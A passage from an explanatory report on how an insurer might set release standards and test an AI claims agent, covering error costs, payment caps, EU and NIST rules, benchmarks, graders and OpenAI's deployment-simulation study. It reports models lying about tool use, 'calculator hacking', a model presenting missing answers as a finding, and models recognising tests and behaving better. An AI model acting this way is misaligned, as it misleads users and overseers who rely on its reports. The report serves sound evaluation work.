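Now suppose one claim in 2,000 also goes badly wrong, at a cost of $20,000. This happens five times a month and costs $100,000, so the insurer loses $78,000 a month. This assumes that claims handlers never make the same mistake. If they made it once a month, the agent's four extra severe failures would cost $80,000, and the insurer would still lose $58,000.

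The insurer might still be able to release the agent if it caps the payments the agent can make on its own. Suppose ordinary software sends every payment above $2,000, about a tenth of all claims, to a claims handler, and the agent's error rates are the same on the rest.

| Per month | Ordinary errors only | With severe failures | With a $2,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent handles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
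| Saving | $30,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| Cost of extra ordinary errors | $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,200 |
| Cost of severe failures | none | $100,000 | up to $9,000 |
| Result | $22,000 gain | $78,000 loss | at least $10,800 gain |

The last column applies only if the money paid out is the only harm from a severe failure. A cap would not stop the agent from sending one customer's medical records to another.

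The insurer can also use these sums to set its targets. Without severe failures, the agent breaks even at 750 extra errors a month, an error rate of 11.5%. The insurer might set its limit at 8%, which leaves $14,000 a month for costs that the calculation omits. If it requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, 24 errors in 400 claims would narrowly fail, because the true rate could be as high as 8.3%, but 60 errors in 1,000 would pass.

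The agent breaks even at 1.1 severe failures a month, or about one in 9,000 claims. Showing by testing alone that it fails no more often than that would take about 27,000 claims without a severe failure. A test of 400 claims would be almost useless for this purpose, because an agent that fails severely once in 2,000 claims has an 82% chance of completing the test without a severe failure. It makes more sense to require the cap.

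The $40 figure has to include what errors cost customers. A wrong refusal can save the insurer money if the customer gives up, so counting only the insurer's own costs would make some of the agent's worst decisions look like savings. The insurer may want a separate limit on wrong refusals for that reason.

| Failure | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Severe, such as paying $20,000 to a stranger | None in the test, and a payment cap that works |
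| Refusing a valid claim | No more often than claims handlers do |
| All wrong decisions together | At most 8% of claims, at 95% confidence |
| Clumsy wording in a correct decision | No limit, but the markers record it |

A good overall rate can hide poor results on flood claims, so the insurer may also want limits for separate groups of claims. Examples of such release tests from Breck and colleagues include an error rate below 5% in each group and a change of less than one percentage point from the previous version.

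Finally, the insurer writes down what would block release and who has the authority to block it. Release would be blocked if the agent missed any condition in the table, if the version changed during the test, or if there were no way to switch the agent off. NIST also advises organisations to document which risks they will not measure, and why. If the insurer has too few flood claims to test the agent on them, it should record this in the standard and have people keep handling those claims.

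### Why the standard comes before the results

IMDA says organisations should set thresholds before testing because this makes them think about which risks are acceptable and prevents "moving goalposts" once they have seen the results. By then, the insurer may have spent months on the project, and its managers may want the agent to pass.

A project team that sets its marking rules after a test can change the result without anyone lying. Suppose an insurer's AI agent makes 24 errors in 400 claims, and its claims handlers make 16. The project team reviews the agent's errors and decides that nine were judgement calls that could reasonably have gone either way. That cuts the agent's error rate from 6% to 3.75%, below the handlers' 4%. Each of the nine decisions may be defensible, but nobody has reviewed the handlers' errors as generously or looked for lucky guesses among the agent's 376 correct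 answers. If the insurer had written its rule for judgement calls before the test, the markers would have applied it to every decision.

IMDA suggests trying the system on a small sample and basing the threshold on the results, which addresses the objection that nobody can set a sensible standard for a new kind of system without first seeing what it can do. The insurer should then leave the claims in that sample out of the final test.

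IMDA also allows an organisation to adjust a threshold after testing. It may tighten the threshold if the harm is worse than expected, or lower it with proper justification, for example if a later safeguard now catches some of the errors. Lowering it in that case is reasonable because fewer errors will cause harm. But a team that wants to pass could easily use the safeguard as an excuse, so the insurer should first confirm that it works and record who approved the change.

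### How much credit to give expected improvement

A sensible rule is that expected improvement may justify a larger pilot but not a lower pass mark, even if the vendor of an agent that fails says the next version will be better. The pass mark reflects the harm that errors cause, and a better version in December does not help a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused in March. A pilot, in which the agent works on a limited share of live claims under supervision, is partly a way to find failures, so it is more useful when the vendor is likely to fix them.

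The best argument against this rule is that waiting can cost far more than releasing early. Suppose the agent has no severe failures but gets 12% of claims wrong. Its 800 extra errors cost $32,000 a month and it saves $30,000, so the insurer would lose $2,000 a month and the agent fails the test. The vendor says that using the agent on all 10,000 claims would cut the error rate to 6% within three months, compared with nine months otherwise. Early release would cost the insurer $6,000 over the first three months. It would then gain $22,000 a month, or $132,000 over the six months it would otherwise have spent waiting.

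The vendor may be wrong, so the insurer should allow for that. If it would stop using the agent after the trial period should the improvement fail to appear, early release pays when

q × d × B > m × L

Here q is the probability that the improvement arrives as promised, d is how many months sooner it arrives with early release, B is the monthly gain from the improved agent, m is the length of the trial in months, and L is the monthly loss during the trial. With these figures, early release is worthwhile even if the vendor has only a 5% chance of being right. An insurer that gave no credit for improvement would be turning down a very favorable bet.

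Early release is a good bet because the agent's errors cost little. If the agent also had the severe failure in one claim in 2,000, it would lose $102,000 a month, or $306,000 over the three months. Early release would then lose money even if the vendor were certain to be right.

The argument also assumes that only full release brings the improvement forward. In a pilot on 1,000 claims a month, the agent would make about 120 errors, which should give the vendor's engineers plenty to work on. Nurture Boss found its assistant's problem with dates after taking notes on dozens of conversations. A pilot would mainly miss rare failures. A failure that affects one claim in 2,000 would turn up about once every two months in the pilot, compared with five times a month after full release. But at $20,000 per failure, finding it that way would cost $100,000 a month.

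The rule is therefore a good default, but it can be wrong when errors cost little and the improvement depends on full use. The insurer could then approve the expected $6,000 loss as an investment, with a fixed budget and end date. It should still record that the agent failed the standard, so nobody later treats the temporary approval as evidence that the agent is reliable.

Delay has a cost even when nobody expects the agent to improve. If the 6% agent has no severe failures, another month of testing costs the insurer $22,000 in lost savings. If it does, each month of use costs $78,000. If a month of testing would reliably reveal the problem, and the insurer would otherwise take a month of live use to notice it, the extra testing is worthwhile when the chance of a severe problem is above 22%. If the insurer would take three months to notice, that threshold falls to about 9%.

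Waiting can also hurt customers. After a major storm, claims may sit in a queue for six weeks without the agent, and some families could be better off with a fast decision that is slightly more likely to be wrong. This may justify a lower pass mark for storm claims, because the alternative is worse than usual. The insurer can write that exception into the standard before a storm happens.

### What maturity scales can show

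An organisation may prefer a ready-made scale to writing its own standard. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts a scale that NASA uses for spacecraft. Its levels measure how far a team has developed and checked a technology, whereas the levels in *CAGE-1* are levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| 0: First principles | State the idea, its mathematical basis and a research plan |
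| 1: Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample data |
| 2: Proof of principle | Test it in simulated conditions and write formal requirements |
| 3: System development | Write well-designed prototype code with tests |
| 4: Proof of concept | Show that it is useful on real data from the intended use |
| 5: Capability | Complete the research checks and draft the product's requirements |
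| 6: Application development | Bring the code up to product quality and check legal compliance |
| 7: Integration | Connect it to existing systems and test critical situations |
| 8: Flight-ready | Show that it works in its final form, then decide whether to deploy |
| 9: Deployment | Monitor it, and return to Level 7 or lower after any change to a component |

At Level 0, the head of the research team is the only reviewer. By Level 8, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system reviews every requirement and the evidence for it. A system's level is that of its least mature part, so a well-tested model connected to a new, untested payment tool is an immature system.

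At Level 4, Lavin and colleagues require real data from the intended use. An agent that another insurer has deployed may therefore be at Level 9 there but below Level 4 for this insurer's claims. A vendor that quotes a readiness level should say which job the level refers to.

Google's ML Test Score has 28 tests, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with full marks in three sections and one point for monitoring scores 1.

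A system that scores 0 is closer to a research project than a product. A system that scores up to 1 may have serious gaps, and a score of up to 2 means the team has made a first pass at the basics. Systems that score up to 3 are reasonably tested, those that score up to 5 have enough automated testing and monitoring for critical work, and anything higher is exceptional.

Checklists like this can expose gaps. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared all its model's inputs. Another realised that it would not notice if its worldwide service began making poor predictions in a single country.

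However, the ML Test Score gives points for running tests, whatever the results. An agent that gets 12% of claims wrong could score as well as one that gets 2% wrong if both teams measured the error rate in the same way. Every test is also worth the same points, so a team could make up for a missing rollback procedure with an easier test in the same section. Breck and colleagues say that the scores generally matched people's impressions of Google's systems, but they do not report whether high-scoring systems failed less often. They designed the tests mainly for models that learn continuously from labelled data, so many fit a claims agent poorly.

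Lavin and colleagues' scale is closer to a release standard because the Level 8 panel checks the results against written requirements. But the organisation still has to set those requirements, and the panel could approve an agent because it meets a 15% error limit, even if the insurer can tolerate only 8%. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that an organisation can become very good at showing it completed an assessment without showing it assessed the right risk. The insurer could still use either scale to check that it has monitoring, a rollback procedure and someone responsible for each.

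### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to set a standard before testing them. Under Article 9, providers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the provider to choose the figures for these standards.

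These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a safety component. The amendment cites delays in the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance.

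A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer should not rely on this exemption for an agent that its vendor keeps redesigning. Buying from an American vendor does not avoid the rules either, because the Act covers providers that put systems into service in the EU, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act).

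The insurance entry in Annex III concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that decides home and motor claims is probably not high-risk under it. Other laws on insurance, data protection and discrimination may still apply. The insurer could follow the Article 9 procedure voluntarily, since it is close to what a careful buyer would do.

In the United States, NIST has published guidance on evaluating and deploying AI systems, but none of it gives the insurer a pass mark. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST says the decision to deploy a system should depend on its relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context. *Manage*, part of the accompanying playbook, adds that organisations should decide whether a system meets its stated objectives and whether to deploy it at all, because AI may be the wrong solution. NIST is revising the framework.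 In August 2026, it also published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own objectives, and took comments until 6 October.

Singapore's guidance is also voluntary but gives more practical detail. IMDA asks organisations to consider five risks before release: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through malicious instructions. Each organisation chooses the risks that matter for its application, sets a threshold for each and tests the whole application. If the results are poor, it then tests the parts. For agents, Singapore AISI recommends a test environment with the same tools, memory and safeguards as the real one, but isolated from live systems. It also warns that tools can return malformed results or stop working. The insurer's standard should therefore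 specify what the agent must do if the policy database is unavailable, such as passing the claim to a person without making a payment.

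## Testing on the organisation's own past work

Once the insurer has written its release standard, it needs to test whether the agent meets it. A well-chosen set of the insurer's old claims is the best stand-in for the claims the agent would handle next month. Vendors will offer public benchmark scores, which are free and good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but they don't measure how the agent handles this insurer's claims, which the standard covers.

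### Why public scores are not enough

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 65%.

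The 65% is the share of items the models met on the checklists Epoch would use for an employee's work, not the share of tasks they completed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

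Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met its employee standard on any task, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the remaining tasks were the ones AI had not yet mastered. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

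Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make AI systems look better than they are. Benchmark designers often want to measure progress over earlier AI, so they don't compare it with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and could not find enough information about the other four. Scores also depend on the harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the organiser's standard harness and 99.9% in another, according to EconoTimes (2026), and OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement.

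A public benchmark can get closer to what a buyer needs. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent product on 94 tasks collected from seven companies. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100, while the same model averaged 53.45 in Codex.

| Kind of work | Example | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement and operations | Choose the cheapest parts that meet a specification | 31 | 88 |
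| Technology research | Report on what became of well-funded start-ups | 48 | 76 |
| Software engineering | Build a mobile app from written requirements | 42 | 71 |
| Finance and investment | Write a market report on a start-up's business | 39 | 70 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | Work out the dates of visits in a clinical trial | 28 | 50 |
| Human resources | Pick candidates to interview from a pile of CVs | 20 | 39 |

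These models came out in late 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. A buyer can learn more from how the scores vary between kinds of work. Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot scored 88 on procurement and 34 on human resources, so its average of 61 is a poor guide to its performance on either. The table does not cover the insurer's own job. The nearest category is healthcare, which includes a few questions about medical insurance.

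### Choosing the cases

*AlphaEval* is probably more useful to the insurer for its method than for its scores. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly, because companies rarely describe their own work accurately at first. One clinical-trial company said it needed Word documents converted into a data format. In the meetings, the researchers learned that someone first had to identify the phase of the trial, extract the rules that applied, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints. If the insurer wrote its test from a job description, it could leave out similar steps. It would discover the omission when experienced claims handlers said they would never have sent answers that the test had marked correct.

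The insurer should then draw the cases at random, because staff who pick examples by hand tend to choose claims that are easy to explain. It should also leave the cases unedited, because rewording a request for clarity can remove what makes it difficult. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model available in December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Weaker models made basic mistakes, such as putting a search term in the wrong field. Stronger models failed mainly where they had to infer something the request did not state. One customer wrote that the name on her account should be set to Sarah Kim. She meant that the shop could find her under that name, but GPT-5 took it as an instruction to change the name.

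A random sample contains few rare cases, so the insurer may want to add more of them and then correct for having done so. Suppose disputed claims and claims with missing paperwork make up 5% of the work. A random sample of 400 claims would include about 20, too few to say much about them. The insurer adds 180 more, which gives it 200 hard claims and 380 ordinary ones. The agent mishandles 50 of the hard claims (25%) and 19 of the ordinary ones (5%). Its raw error rate is 69 out of 580, or 11.9%, but on the real mix of work it is

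0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6.0%

An insurer that forgot to apply the weights would reject an agent that met its 8% limit. If it forgot to add the hard claims, it would have little evidence that the agent gets a quarter of them wrong.

If the insurer samples only closed claims, the recent ones will be mostly easy, because simple claims close in days and disputed ones may take a year. Disputes would then make up a smaller share of the recent claims in the sample than of the older ones. The insurer can avoid this bias by sampling from all claims filed in a period long enough ago that nearly all of them have closed, though policy wording may have changed since then.

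Closed files also include the handler's decision, and often letters and repair invoices that arrived after it. The insurer has to remove the decision and everything that came after it from each file, or the agent may score well by reading what happened next. If the agent refers to a document dated after the decision, or does much better on old files than on new claims, that suggests some of this information has leaked into the test.

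### Removing personal data

Before testing, the insurer removes names, addresses, account numbers and anything else that could identify a customer. Software can find most of these in fixed fields but will miss some in letters and photographs, so a person should read a sample of the cleaned files and count the identifying details that remain.

The software can also remove too much. If it deletes dates, the agent can't tell whether the policy was in force, and if it deletes postcodes, the agent can't tell whether the house is on a flood plain. Consistent made-up details are better than blanks if they preserve the facts that matter, such as the number of days between the storm and the claim. The insurer can check this by asking claims handlers to decide some of the cleaned files. If their decisions differ from the ones they made on the originals, the cleaning has changed the cases.

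The most tempting shortcut may be to leave out difficult files. OpenAI excluded conversations with attachments from the study described below because its software could not process them, and said its results applied best to the remaining conversations. An insurer that did the same would exclude every claim with a photograph of the damage from its test.

### Settling the right answers

Past decisions are a convenient answer key, but they are not always correct. In one of *AlphaEval*'s human resources tasks, the agent picks six of 24 job candidates, and the benchmark scores its choice against the company's real interview decisions. If the company interviewed six, picking at random would score 25% on average. The best combination scored 39% across all the human resources tasks. The agents may be poor judges of candidates, but another recruiter at the same company might not have scored much higher.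 Finding out would require giving the task to a second recruiter.

The insurer can get that information from the two senior claims handlers who decide each sampled claim for its release standard. How often they disagree limits what the test can show. If they disagree on 10% of flood claims, an agent that differs from the answer key on 10% of them may be as good as either handler.

The test set should include some cases that nobody could resolve from the information given, because otherwise it would reward an agent for always deciding. Lu and colleagues included procurement problems with contradictory requirements, and most of the agents' responses invented a "best effort" solution instead of saying that none existed. The insurer's equivalent is a claim that nobody could decide from the file, for which the agent should ask for a document or hand the claim to a person.

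Faults in the answer key tend to show up as patterns. When every system fails the same claim, the key may be wrong or a document may be missing. When a strong agent disagrees with the key on some claims, handlers should recheck those claims and a similar number where it agreed. If they recheck only the disagreements, the corrections will all favour the agent.

### Checking the graders

People can mark a few hundred claims, but larger tests usually need software or another language model to do some of the marking. Software can check whether a payment amount is correct, but a language model has to judge whether a refusal letter explains the decision properly.

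Lu and colleagues tested their model grader against two experts on 1,000 individual judgements. The experts, one stricter than the other, agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The model agreed with the strict expert 85.0% of the time and with the lenient one 89.7%, so it was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other. However, it agreed more often with the lenient expert, which is worse for a release test than siding with the strict one.

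Claude Opus 4.6, the model that came top, was also the grader. Language models are known to prefer their own output, which might explain some of its lead. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Opus also did best on the procurement tasks, where a program checks most of the results.

Raw agreement can mislead when most decisions are correct. If the agent gets 94% of claims right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 94% of the time while catching no mistakes. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

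kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. In *AlphaEval*, kappa was 0.69 between the two experts, and 0.70 and 0.78 between the model and each expert. The insurer should also calculate how many of the mistakes found by experts the grader caught, because it needs this figure to correct its reliability claim. It should repeat the check whenever the grader or the marking rules change. A grader's standards can also shift once a system is in use.

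### Keeping cases back

The insurer should split the finished set in two before anyone runs an agent on it. It can give one part to the vendor for finding and fixing faults, and keep the other for the final test. That test sends the held-out claims through the vendor's service, so the contract should forbid the vendor from reading, storing or training on them.

A leak would make the agent score higher on the held-out claims than on claims that customers filed after the vendor finished the version. Newer claims can also differ for other reasons, such as a storm, so the insurer should compare claims of similar kinds. The held-out set can also become outdated as standards change. Several companies in *AlphaEval* raised their standards during the project as the agents improved, and a company that does this has to mark the old results again before comparing them with new ones.

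Testing a system on the organisation's past work takes a lot of effort, and many companies skip it. Of 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task. Sixty-three percent had little confidence that model updates were improving their products.

### Replaying past work

A test set of a few hundred claims can measure common mistakes. To find unusual ones, the insurer needs to run the agent on far more cases, with people reviewing each one less closely. OpenAI has published the most detailed study of how to do this, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, and the full paper is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.

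OpenAI starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details. It picks a user's message at random from these conversations, deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply, and has the new model reply instead. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and a grading model counts the known kinds. OpenAI uses the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in these ways after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI applies the same grading model to real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

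The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing disallowed sexual content. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight, but they publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts are fair and blind, but only the March set could have informed the decision to release.

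### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show the range:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
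| Disallowed content about violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the last behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would almost disappear. Calculator hacking instead became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

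Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

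The other method, which assumes that the new model will behave exactly like the last one, was much harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not better overall on the score the team had chosen in advance. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably stresses that group because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly on a group chosen because its rates changed.

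All these behaviours are also rare, whereas the insurer is mainly concerned with ordinary mistakes. A 6% mistake rate would be 6,000 per 100,000 claims, about 19 times the highest rate in the table, and the study gives no direct evidence about forecasting mistakes that common. If those forecasts were also off by a factor of 1.5, a forecast of 6% would mean a true rate anywhere from 4% to 9%, a range that includes the insurer's 8% limit. A good replay result therefore supports moving on to supervised live work, and after a poor one the insurer has reason to stop before any customer is involved.

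There is less evidence that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour works. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the audit then. But calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and it was fairly common, which made it rather easy to find.

### Where the errors come from

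A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not match the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes with an extra run. After GPT-5.4's release, they took users' conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with the same model. The messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of the messages, they compared this run with the original forecast, which used conversations from GPT-5.2.

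The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the simulation was inaccurate mainly because it generated replies through different software from the live product, and has since corrected this.

An organisation that already uses an agent can use this check by replaying last month's work with the current version before replaying it with a new one. If the current version pays 3% of claims wrongly in real use but 6% in the replay, the replay is faulty, and its results for the new version can't be relied on until someone finds out why.

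For a typical behaviour, OpenAI's misbehaviour rates also varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. OpenAI had drawn messages from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. An insurer with seasonal claims may get better forecasts from the same months of the previous year.

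### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder with an agent, because what it does next depends on what its tools return. An agent connected to the insurer's live systems may send real money during the test, but without its tools it gets stuck at the first step. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in a single task.

They used a second language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent issued a command, this model wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. To make its responses realistic, they gave it four kinds of help:

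- the original run, so that it could repeat a response when the new agent issued the same command, including any temporary failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a database of past commands and responses from other conversations;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

Another model tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It would mistake a perfect simulation for the real run half the time. It made this mistake 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. The trial used about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's staff, limited to those with the complete code available.

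A simulated response can be convincing but wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible policy limit, the agent may pay a plausible but incorrect amount. More relevant evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, though OpenAI says they were only just within the margin of error. Versions of GPT-5.4 also both wrote and judged the simulations, so a different judge might have noticed more.

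The insurer's tools are simpler, and it could probably reproduce most of them without a model. It could restore the policy database as it stood on the day of each claim and let the agent look things up in it. Payment commands would go to a dummy system that records them and confirms receipt. Replay is harder when the agent does something the original handler did not. If it asks the customer for a second repair quote, the file has no reply, and the insurer would learn little from a made-up one. It is safer to stop the replay there and have someone judge whether the request was sensible. OpenAI avoids most of this problem in chat by replaying only one reply at a time, and found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that replayed several.

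### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. If a model has inferred what the evaluator wants, its test results show only how it can behave, just as a careful drive during a driving test shows only how the student can drive.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They showed complete records of the model's behaviour to a separate copy of it and asked whether each record came from real use or an evaluation. They also had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested for good behaviour, or about oversight in general.

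| | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for good behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning mentions oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The model recognised the ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these cues because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons. The model mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, and many of these came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

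A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled every run on one programming benchmark as a test, but its reasoning during those runs never mentioned being tested for good behaviour. On tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers, its reasoning mentioned this 27% of the time. Test awareness is therefore probably a more serious problem for tests of honesty and restraint than for tests of skill.

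The replay in this comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue GPT-5.2's own conversations, which is the easiest case. A different model might detect that the earlier replies are not in its style. The insurer can run a simple version of the same check by mixing its test claims with recent real ones and asking the agent's model to tell them apart. If the model identifies the test claims because, for example, every customer is called Smith and every loss is a round number, the insurer can change those details.

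### Organisations with no AI conversations to replay

OpenAI could replay millions of ChatGPT conversations because its product was already in use. An organisation buying its first AI system has no such records. Williams and colleagues tested whether conversations from elsewhere could be used instead. They took them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

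The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used the forecasts to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for behaviours that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

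WildChat can thus show roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common in a chatbot, but it is too weak a basis for choosing between two similar chatbots. It would be nearly useless for measuring how well an agent decides insurance claims. Still, the result suggests that old conversations can be informative even when another system took part in them, which is encouraging for an organisation whose records involve people rather than an AI system.

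The insurer has many such records. It can take a claim up to the point where a handler made a decision and let the agent decide instead. It can do the same with emails from customers and transcripts of calls. OpenAI did not test records of human work in its study, and customers may write differently to a machine, perhaps more briefly or with more attempts to trick it. This difference should matter less the more the agent's work consists of deciding from documents.

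Replay could also help with severe failures, which need a test of about 27,000 claims, or less than three months of old claims. Each file records who received the money and how much, so software could flag every replayed payment that went to a different person or was more than, say, $5,000 above the recorded amount, and handlers would review only those. This would miss mistakes that the original handler also made, and frauds that nobody had yet tried when the files were new. The insurer should therefore keep its payment cap even if the replay finds no severe failures.

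### When customers change and failures are very rare

A replay shows how the new system would have handled the old work, but the work may change after rollout. People ask more of a more capable model, and new products, world events and the seasons also change what they ask for. OpenAI's forecasts held up reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that they would hold up after a sudden jump in what a model can do. For the insurer, moving from human handlers to an agent might be such a jump. The old files can't show how customers would respond to the agent. Customers who learn that a machine approves small claims within seconds may file more of them, and some may split a large claim into several small ones.

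Replays can also miss very rare failures, because even a large sample may contain none. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. New kinds of failure are even harder to detect, because an audit may need several examples to reveal a pattern. When OpenAI's team audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, it assumed it would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, it could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies.

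Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias, as the insurer did with its hard claims. They also point to work on extrapolating from common behaviour to rare behaviour, including Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Anthropic's method relies on the fact that a model's replies vary. A prompt that produces a harmless reply today might produce a harmful one in every millionth attempt. The researchers estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test and look at the highest ones. As the number of prompts grows, so does the highest probability among them, and it does so in a regular way. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, then approximately

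−log p = C × n⁻ᵇ

where the small test supplies C and b. The curve has the same shape as Duane's for failure rates.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts triggers the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 triggers it once in 10,000. If p is the worst prompt's probability of triggering the behaviour, −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 would trigger the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A behaviour that the test would almost certainly not have shown could then occur regularly in wide use.

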